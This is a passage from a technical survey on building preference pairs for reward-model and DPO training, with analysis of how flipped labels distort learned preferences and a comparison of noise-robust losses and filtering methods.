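A response can also become worse without any editing if it is moved to a different prompt. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used this idea in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) to train an AI judge without human preference labels. They had a language model answer each of 20,582 reasoning prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the same model then wrote a similar one with a different meaning and gave a good answer to it. They used this second answer as the rejected response to the original prompt.

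For the ibuprofen question, the altered prompt might ask about taking ibuprofen with antibiotics. The answer could be fluent, careful and accurate, but it wouldn't help someone who takes blood pressure tablets. Because both responses are meant to be well written, the rejected one is less likely to stand out for bad writing.

The assigned label is invalid if the second answer also suits the original prompt. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues had the judge compare each pair up to 15 times and dropped the pair if no verdict matched the label. This check is weak because a judge that picks the "wrong" response nine times in ten would still match the label at least once in 15 independent attempts with probability $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79 percent. Training then uses one of the matching verdicts and ignores the rest.

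After one round of training with altered prompts, the judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 83.8 percent. The score was 80.7 when the model was instead told to write a bad answer to the original prompt. After five rounds with altered prompts, the judge reached 88.3, compared with 87.0 for the best round of similar training on human labels from HelpSteer2. But its agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed, rising from 77.8 to 78.9 percent. The method seems to have helped the judge much more with the kinds of errors in RewardBench than with the preferences in MT-Bench.

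Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used answers to completely unrelated prompts. Their concern was that a reward model can learn features that predict the winner whatever the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase. For each preference pair, they drew two other pairs at random. This gives six responses, two written for the prompt and four written for other prompts. The six can form 15 pairs, which get their labels by three rules:

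- If both responses belong to the prompt, the old label stays. This is the original pair.
- If only one belongs, it wins, even if it lost its original comparison. There are eight such pairs.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie. There are six such pairs.

The second rule breaks the link between winning and style. In the eight mixed pairs, former winners and former losers appear equally often on each side. Even if former winners tend to be longer, the chosen responses in these pairs are not longer on average than the rejected ones, so a reward model that only counts words gains nothing.

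Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This assumption is doubtful for unsafe requests, and their training data includes a safety dataset. Suppose someone asks how to break into a house, and the rejected response explains how. If the unrelated response is "I can't help with that", the second rule labels the burglary instructions as the better response. The third rule can fail similarly, since a refusal and a cake recipe aren't equally good replies to that request.

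Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model to filter them. They used it to score a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the assigned label by at least 0.2, counting a tie as 0.5. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the filter kept roughly a third of the pairs it scored.

The filter selects for disagreement, so it also tends to keep pairs with wrong labels. If 2 percent of the assigned labels are wrong and the filter keeps all the wrong ones but only a third of the rest, almost 6 percent of the remaining labels are wrong.

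The new pairs still improved a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it, from 80.61 to 84.15 percent on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard and 5 on Safety but fell by 4 on Reasoning, where Liu and colleagues think style was already less of a problem.

Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to label data for DPO. The language model trained on the ordinary reward model's labels had a length-corrected win rate of 33.46 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.49 percent for the one trained on RRM's labels. An existing method that corrects only for length reached 48.29 percent, so most of the improvement may come from removing the preference for long answers. The ties contributed little, since the win rate without them was 51.73 percent.

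In the clearest test of robustness, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses and trained both kinds of reward model on the modified data. They then added the phrase at random to newly generated answers and had each model select the best. RRM was less likely than the other model to select answers with the phrase. Because the phrase was added at random, any preference for it had to come from the training data.

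### Editing one quality at a time

Unrelated answers can teach a reward model to pay attention to the prompt, but not to distinguish between two relevant answers. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that are meant to differ in a single quality. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model first lists five qualities that matter for the prompt, such as factual accuracy. For each quality, it then writes an improved version of the rejected answer and a worse version of the chosen one.

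Each edited answer is compared only with its own original. The improved version beats the original, and the original beats the worse version. The old label isn't used because it doesn't show how an improved loser compares with the old winner. In the splicing example, raising B's ending from 1 to 4 brings B's total to 7, so the new B beats both the old B and A, the original winner.

Crome's design also makes signs of editing less useful for predicting which response is preferred. The edited response always loses in POVID and always wins in CLAIR, but in Crome it wins after an improvement and loses after a degradation. A reward model could still learn to distinguish the two kinds of edit.

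Crome then shows pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when $\Delta=0$. Two ibuprofen answers shown with a question about driving tests should therefore get the same score, even if one is longer or has bullet points.

The ties matter because edits rarely change just one quality. Making an answer clearer may also make it shorter, and language models sometimes add formality or remove formatting without being asked. The theorem offered in support of Crome assumes ideal edits that change only the intended quality, though the paper acknowledges that real edits also change others. Paraphrased ties, which assume that rewording leaves an answer equally good, did worse on RewardBench than ties with unrelated questions.

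Crome's checks are automatic. A language model reviews the list of qualities, a program scores the fluency of the edits, and an ordinary reward model removes pairs whose labels it already predicts well, using the same 0.2 threshold as RRM. None of these checks shows that a reader would prefer the improved answer, and the last one again tends to keep pairs whose labels may be wrong.

The table compares reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-it, all trained on UltraFeedback with different additions.

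| Training data | Held-out UltraFeedback (%) | RewardBench (%) | reWordBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| With RRM's pairs | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
| With Crome's pairs, edited by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 |
| With Crome's pairs, edited by Gemma-3-27B-IT | – | 85.15 | 67.90 |

Crome improved accuracy on both benchmarks with almost no loss on the original kind of data. Its advantage over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8 points to 3 when a weaker model did the editing, so the quality of the edits matters. The reWordBench pairs were reconstructed because the original set wasn't public.

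RRM's benefits also changed with the training data. In this comparison, RRM lowered accuracy on Safety from 77.48 to 74.70 percent, while Crome reached 87.14 percent. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, RRM had raised Safety accuracy.

### Checking assigned labels with people

Developers can check assigned labels with the same kind of blind relabeling study as inherited ones. The sample should come from the data left after filtering, because filtering can raise the share of wrong labels. Each method of constructing pairs needs its own estimate of label error, since labels based on inserted errors could be reliable while labels based on supposed improvements are not.

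An assigned label contains no error from an earlier annotator, so the correction for disagreement is slightly different from the one for inherited labels. Let $r$ be the share of new judgments that contradict the assigned label, and $d$ the share of cases in which two people judging the same pair disagree. If their errors are independent and equally common on all pairs, the share of wrong labels is

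$$\frac12\left[1-\frac{1-2r}{\sqrt{1-2d}}\right]$$

With $d=0.32$, people would contradict 20 percent of the labels even if every label were right. If they contradict 26 percent, about 10 percent of the labels are wrong. For pairs labeled as ties, the study should instead report how often people agree on a winner.

A model can still learn the wrong thing from correct labels, as POVID shows, so developers also need to test for marks of editing. They can train a separate model to pick out the chosen response without seeing the prompt or image, and measure how often it succeeds. They can also have the same editor insert an error into one response and rewrite the other without changing its content. Both responses then show signs of rewriting, so the difference between them is more likely to be the inserted error.

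## How flipped labels change what a model learns

Any of these transformations can leave a dataset with some wrong labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs they belong to. Flips spread evenly over a dataset mostly weaken the preferences a model learns, but flips concentrated on one quality can reverse the model's preference about that quality.

### Flips that hit every pair equally

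Let $p$ be the probability that a fresh judge prefers response A to response B, and suppose a transformation flips every label with the same probability $f$. A label favors A if the judge would prefer A and the label survived, or if the judge would prefer B and the label flipped. The share of labels favoring A is therefore

$$q=(1-f)\,p+f\,(1-p)=(1-2f)\,p+f$$

A reward model learns preferences only from the labels, so with enough data it predicts $q$ instead of $p$, and the lead it gives A is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If A's true lead is 2, then $p$ is 0.88. With a flip rate of 20 percent, $q$ is 0.73 and the learned lead is 0.99. At that rate, $q$ can't exceed 0.8 even if everyone prefers A, so the learned lead is at most $\log 4$, or 1.39.

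| True lead | Learned lead, 10% flips | Learned lead, 20% flips | Learned lead, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The preference order stays the same as long as the flip rate $f$ is below one half, because $q$ is then above one half whenever $p$ is. Small leads are multiplied by about $1-2f$, and large leads shrink proportionally more. At 20 percent flips, a true lead of 5 looks only slightly larger than a true lead of 2, so the model has trouble telling a dangerous answer from a mediocre one.

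The shrunken leads also stop adding up. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the labels imply leads of 0.99 for each of those pairs but only 1.32 for A over C. No set of scores can match all three leads, so the reward model can only approximate them.

With unlimited data, training a language model on these scores would do little harm. The exact solution that DPO is based on multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is A's lead over B. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 0.99 multiplies the odds by about 19,000, so the model would still almost always choose A.

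Real datasets are limited and usually have one label per pair, so the model can't average many labels for the same two texts. It has to rely on similar pairs, and it may memorize the mistakes instead. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates how much more data a simplified model needs when trained with a version of DPO that corrects for flips. To guarantee the same performance as DPO with clean labels, it needs roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many pairs, where $f$ is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many when 20 percent of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40 percent are.

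### What random flips cost in practice

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They took the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as true, corrupted the resulting labels to a chosen degree, and used them to train a much smaller language model with DPO. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering users in a dialogue.

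Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This pattern fits the formula for data requirements, in which the amount of data needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Training still helped slightly at 45 percent noise but made the model worse at 50 percent, when the labels were random.

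Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on HH-RLHF, and had GPT-5 compare its answers with those of the same model before preference training. The model trained with ordinary DPO won 85.4 percent of comparisons with no added flips, 80.4 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, and 69.8 percent with 40 percent flipped. The win rate of Qwen-3-1.7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, fell from 75.4 to 68.2 to 58.2 percent at the same flip rates.

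HH-RLHF already contained wrong labels before these experiments reversed any. If 20 percent of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 20 percent would raise the share of wrong labels only to 32 percent, because some reversals would correct existing errors. Reversing 40 percent would raise it to 44 percent. DPO still won well over half of its comparisons with 40 percent of labels reversed, so it can learn a good deal from very poor labels when the errors are random.

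### Flips concentrated on one value

Transformations flip labels more often for some kinds of preference than for others. Suppose a developer has a language model rewrite 1,000 pairs in concise prose. In 900 of them, people prefer one answer for its substance, and the rewrite flips 5 percent of the labels. In the other 100, the two answers are equally informative and people prefer the one that is more honest about its uncertainty. The model removes the most hedging from the answers that had the most, so in 70 of these pairs the original winner now sounds more certain than the other answer, and the inherited label marks the less candid text as preferred.

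The dataset contains $45+70=115$ flips, a rate of 11.5 percent. If the flips were spread evenly, they would be fairly harmless, since a true lead of 2 would shrink to 1.34. But in the 100 pairs about candor, only 30 percent of the labels favor the more candid text, even if every judge would choose it. The learned lead is $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$, so the model learns to prefer the less candid answer. Collecting more data in the same way would make the model learn this preference more reliably.

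Testing the model on held-out pairs from the same dataset would overstate how good it is. A model that preferred substance and candor would match 855 of the 900 substance labels and 30 of the 100 candor labels, for an accuracy of 88.5 percent. A model that preferred substance and false confidence would match 855 and 70, or 92.5 percent, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose the wrong model. Correct labels would reveal the problem, but the second model would still score 90 percent overall, so the developer would need to measure accuracy on the candor pairs separately.

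Training can turn this modest preference into near-total avoidance of the candid answer. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of −0.85 multiplies the odds of that answer by $(3/7)^{10}$, or about 1/4,800, at the exact solution. Training usually stops well short of that solution, but it moves the model toward it.

How broadly the model applies what it learned from the 100 rewritten pairs depends on the rest of the data. If the better answers in the 900 substance pairs also tend to be more candid, training on those pairs moves the model back toward candor. If the better and worse answers are equally candid, the model learns about candor only from the 100 rewritten pairs, and it may apply what it learned to medical or legal questions that those pairs didn't cover.

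### Truncation and misplaced credit

Truncation can distort a value even when no label favors the worse full response. The label still reflects the content after the cut, but that content earns no reward, so training instead rewards whatever tends to accompany it earlier in the response.

Suppose people slightly dislike a hesitant opening, which lowers a response's score by 0.5, and greatly value a warning near the end, which raises it by 2. If responses with hesitant openings are 60 percentage points more likely to contain the warning, a model trained only on the openings will give hesitation a value of roughly

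$$-0.5+0.6\times 2=0.7$$

This treats the score as a sum and is only approximate, but it shows how a mild fault can come to count as a strength. The concise rewrite made the model less candid, while this cut teaches it to sound cautious whether or not it says anything useful.

Qi and colleagues' results for instruction following suggest that some values are more vulnerable to this than others. Adjusting for a flip rate can't solve the problem, because it changes how much the model relies on the label but doesn't restore the missing warning.

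### Does it matter which labels flip?

Gao and colleagues concluded that different types of noise cause similar harm, which seems to contradict the candor example. The first type they tested flipped labels at random. The second chose the better response with a probability that rose with its lead in score, so close pairs flipped more often. The third added random errors to each response's score before comparing them, which also affects close pairs most.

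None of the three kinds of noise was tied to a value such as candor or safety. In all three, the better response in any pair was still more likely than not to be labeled as preferred. The finding therefore doesn't show what happens when most labels of a certain kind are wrong. The main measure was a win rate based on a single overall score, which could hide the loss of one quality if the others held up.

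Gao and colleagues also considered a kind of noise from robotics where the judge looks only at the last part of each candidate, but they left it out because people don't usually judge text by its ending. Truncation does nearly the reverse by keeping only the first part, so a version of that test would have been useful here.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *SAFER*. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and used the models' internal activity to estimate how strongly each pair taught safe behavior. They then reversed the labels on the 5 percent of pairs with the highest estimates, retrained the models and compared the results with those from reversing a random 5 percent.

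| RewardBench score (%) | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random 5% reversed | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Safety-related 5% reversed | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The overall flip rate was the same, but only the targeted flips seriously harmed safety. They did not lower the chat score, so a developer who checked only chat quality would have missed the harm.

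This is close to a worst case, because Shi and colleagues chose the most influential pairs, and a paraphraser would hit those pairs less precisely. Safety accuracy also stayed well above 50 percent, so the models hadn't generally reversed their preference. The experiment tested reward models, so it doesn't show how a language model trained with them would behave. But it does show that a 5 percent flip rate can be harmless or damaging depending on which pairs are flipped.

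*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests label flips that depend on features of the texts, such as their length. A simulated annotator used these features to give each pair a flip probability, and the researchers reversed the labels on pairs whose probability was above a threshold. One of their datasets, HH_Golden, is very easy because its chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources. With no training labels reversed, a small model trained with DPO ranked 98.9 percent of the test pairs correctly.

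With 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the training labels reversed, the model's accuracy on correctly labeled test pairs was 93.5, 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6 percent. We would expect about 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent if the model had learned the reversed labels as real preferences and applied them to similar test pairs. Random flips should have reduced accuracy much less on such an easy dataset, since most labels of every kind would still have been right. The same mechanism would operate if the flips depended on a value such as candor instead of on length.

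### Corrections to the loss

Several training losses are designed to compensate for flipped labels. Let $\Delta$ be the labeled winner's score minus the other response's score, from either a reward model or DPO, and let $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the ordinary loss.

*Label smoothing*, known as conservative DPO or cDPO when applied to DPO, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

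$$(1-f)\,\ell(\Delta)+f\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

With label smoothing, the loss on each label is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of $1-f$, where $f$ is the flip rate. This prevents the model from becoming certain of a wrong label, but it also shrinks every lead that the flips have already shrunk. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the flips reduce a true lead of 2 in log-odds to 0.99, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.56.

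Robust DPO, or rDPO, the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-f)\,\ell(\Delta)-f\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2f}$$

If we average this loss over correct and flipped labels, the terms for the wrong direction cancel and the loss on clean labels remains. But each label, right or wrong, now has a larger effect on training, so the result is more sensitive to chance. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small model to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40 percent of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier gave its reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as with clean labels. DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

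The method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, unbiased DPO or UDPO, uses

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{f}{1-f}$$

Apart from a constant, this equals $-\log\big[(1-f)\,\sigma(\Delta)+f\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$, the ordinary loss for predicting a label that may have flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had discussed the same expression and set it aside because its average differs from the loss on clean labels. Its minimum is still correct, because with enough data the model's prediction satisfies $(1-2f)\,\sigma(\Delta)+f=q$, which gives $\sigma(\Delta)=p$.

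The UDPO loss has the practical advantage of largely ignoring labels that strongly conflict with the model's scores. If the model scores the labeled winner 5 below the other response, the DPO loss pushes with a strength of 0.99 out of 1, while the UDPO loss with $f$ set to 0.2 pushes with a strength of only 0.02.

Distributionally robust DPO, or Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, doesn't use a flip rate:

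$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

Wu and colleagues' method weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}$, where $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model assigns to the pair's label. At the default $\beta'=1$, a label with a probability of 90 percent gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 10 percent. On HH-RLHF with 40 percent of labels reversed at random, a model trained with this method had a win rate of 61.7 percent against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 49.0 percent for DPO.

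*Soft labels* replace the single bit with a probability $\hat p$, such as the share of annotators who chose the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses it to scale the lead inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

With soft labels, a unanimous pair counts in full and an evenly split pair has no effect. This helps with close calls, but only if people voted on the same texts used in training. If nine of ten people preferred an answer for its candor and a paraphraser then removed its hedges, the soft label of 0.9 is as outdated as the original binary label.

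Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods on Llama-3.2-3B, after searching for the best settings for each.

| Win rate over the starting model (%) | HH-RLHF, 0% added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
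| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing hardly helped, consistent with the double shrinkage. The other three methods recovered most of the performance lost to the flipped labels, but their ranking is less certain. On HH-RLHF, rDPO did slightly better with 20 percent of the labels flipped than with none, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

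### What the corrections do to the candor pairs

Label smoothing, rDPO and UDPO all need a flip rate, which developers in practice choose by trying several values. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss tolerates a rate set too high, as long as it is below one half and people agree on which response is better. When people disagree, overestimating the rate exaggerates their preferences. For example, if the true rate is 10 percent and the developer sets it to 20 percent, a log-odds lead of 1 becomes 1.44.

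All of these experiments flipped labels at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that existing corrections mostly assume uniform error rates, and that learning from labels whose errors depend on the pair is an open challenge. The rewritten dataset shows how assuming a uniform rate can go wrong. Suppose the developer measures the overall flip rate correctly and gives that figure, 11.5 percent, to each method that needs one. The table shows the win probability each loss would assign to the better response, given unlimited data and judges who all agree.

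| Loss | Substance pairs (5% flipped) | Candor pairs (70% flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 95% | 30% |
| Label smoothing | 85% | 35% |
| rDPO or UDPO | Toward 100% | 24% |
| Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$ | Toward 100% | Toward 0% |
| Correct flip rate for each group | 100% | 100% |

The methods that work best against random flips make the candor problem worse. rDPO and UDPO treat the 70 percent majority as a real preference weakened by noise, and strengthen it. Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that agree with the model's current ranking, so once the model ranks false confidence higher, the 30 correct labels are treated as errors and lose weight. Wang and colleagues suggest handling flip rates that vary between pairs by setting the assumed rate high enough for the worst case, but their loss requires a rate below one half, so no permitted setting covers this group, where most labels are wrong.

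Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO or FA-DPO, gives each pair $i$ its own flip rate:

$$-\log\big[(1-f_i)\,\sigma(\Delta_i)+f_i\,\sigma(-\Delta_i)\big]$$

This is the UDPO loss with a varying rate. When $f_i$ exceeds one half, training reverses direction, so the labels on the candor pairs would count as evidence for the opposite preference. With 40 percent of UltraFeedback labels flipped according to features of the text, a small model trained with this loss ranked 70.8 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for DPO, 53.9 percent for cDPO and 47.7 percent for rDPO. The drop from DPO to rDPO fits the prediction that a uniform correction can worsen the effect of such flips.

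The difficulty is finding $f_i$. Xu and colleagues estimate it during training from how long the responses are, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. Their simulated flips depended on similar features, which favored the estimator, although they let it use only length. The estimator could miss flips that depend on candor, because two answers that differ in candor can be equally long and predictable.

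The labels alone can't show how many of them flipped. If 30 percent of labels favor the candid answer, everyone may prefer candor and 70 percent of the labels may have flipped, or most people may prefer the confident answer and no labels flipped. Both explanations predict the same data. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right preferences if the flip model is accurate, but someone has to judge the transformed texts to know whether it is accurate for a value like candor.

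### Relabeling or discarding pairs

A developer can start by relabeling a random 5 percent of a dataset to estimate its flip rate, as *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) suggests. For the 1,000 rewritten pairs, that sample would contain 50 pairs, and only about five would concern candor, too few to reveal the problem. The sample should therefore include many more pairs from any group where the transformation might affect something people value.

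If judges contradict a group's labels more often than they agree with them, the flip rate is probably above one half. This check doesn't need a correction for baseline disagreement, because ordinary errors move the share of contradictions toward one half but not past it. Otherwise, it depends on the same assumptions as the full estimate.

If a developer knows that a group's labels are mostly flipped, reversing them all is better than leaving them. In the candor group, this would reduce the wrong labels from 70 to 30. But by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, 100 labels with 30 percent errors are worth only about 16 clean ones. Having people judge all 100 pairs again would be better. With three people per pair, this would take 300 judgments, compared with 3,000 for the whole dataset.

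Relabeling with a reward model is cheaper but less reliable. *RLTHF* also reversed the 20 percent of labels that a reward model contradicted in a set of Reddit summaries. The win rate of a model trained on them rose only from 59.4 to 60.2 percent, a smaller gain than on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on the rewritten pairs would contradict the 30 correct candor labels, so this method would reverse them too.

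Discarding labels makes most sense when the flip rate is close to one half, since the labels then carry almost no information, or when people can't tell the responses apart. Zhang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF pairs by how a reward model's loss on them changed during training. Some pairs had unstable losses and near-random predictions, and people who inspected them found many hard to judge. Reinforcement learning gave better results with a reward model trained only on the more consistent half of the data than with one trained on all of it.

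The full method trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model trains on the pairs that have the lowest loss under the other model. This works better than training one model on the pairs where its own loss is lowest, which reinforces its mistakes. With 40 percent of HH-RLHF labels reversed at random, the paired models scored 74.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 67.6 percent for the single model trained on its own selections and 64.4 percent for standard training.

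Two models can still share a mistake if they learn from the same flipped labels. Suppose such a filter worked perfectly by its own standard and removed every label that went against the majority in its group. It would remove the 45 wrong labels on substance and the 30 correct ones on candor. The overall flip rate would fall from 11.5 to 7.6 percent, but every remaining candor label would be wrong. SP-PRM's prefix filter carries a similar risk because it also keeps the labels that match a reward model's preferences.

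A filter aimed at a particular value can do better. Shi and colleagues also used their safety estimates to remove the pairs that seemed to teach safety least or to contradict it. Discarding 4 percent of the pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 percent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent for the larger one, without reducing chat performance. Discarding more didn't help further, possibly because the filter began removing unusual but informative pairs. The filter needs a reward model that already scores safety reasonably well, and a model couldn't learn to do that from data where most safety labels are wrong.

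Gao and colleagues likewise found that filtering out low-confidence pairs helped against some types of noise, but that using a larger $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point did not help.

Discarding the candor pairs would stop the model from learning to prefer false confidence, but it would also remove the only examples meant to teach candor. That is acceptable if another dataset teaches candor. If not, the easiest fix is to restore the original versions of those 100 pairs to the training data, since the labels were given to those texts.
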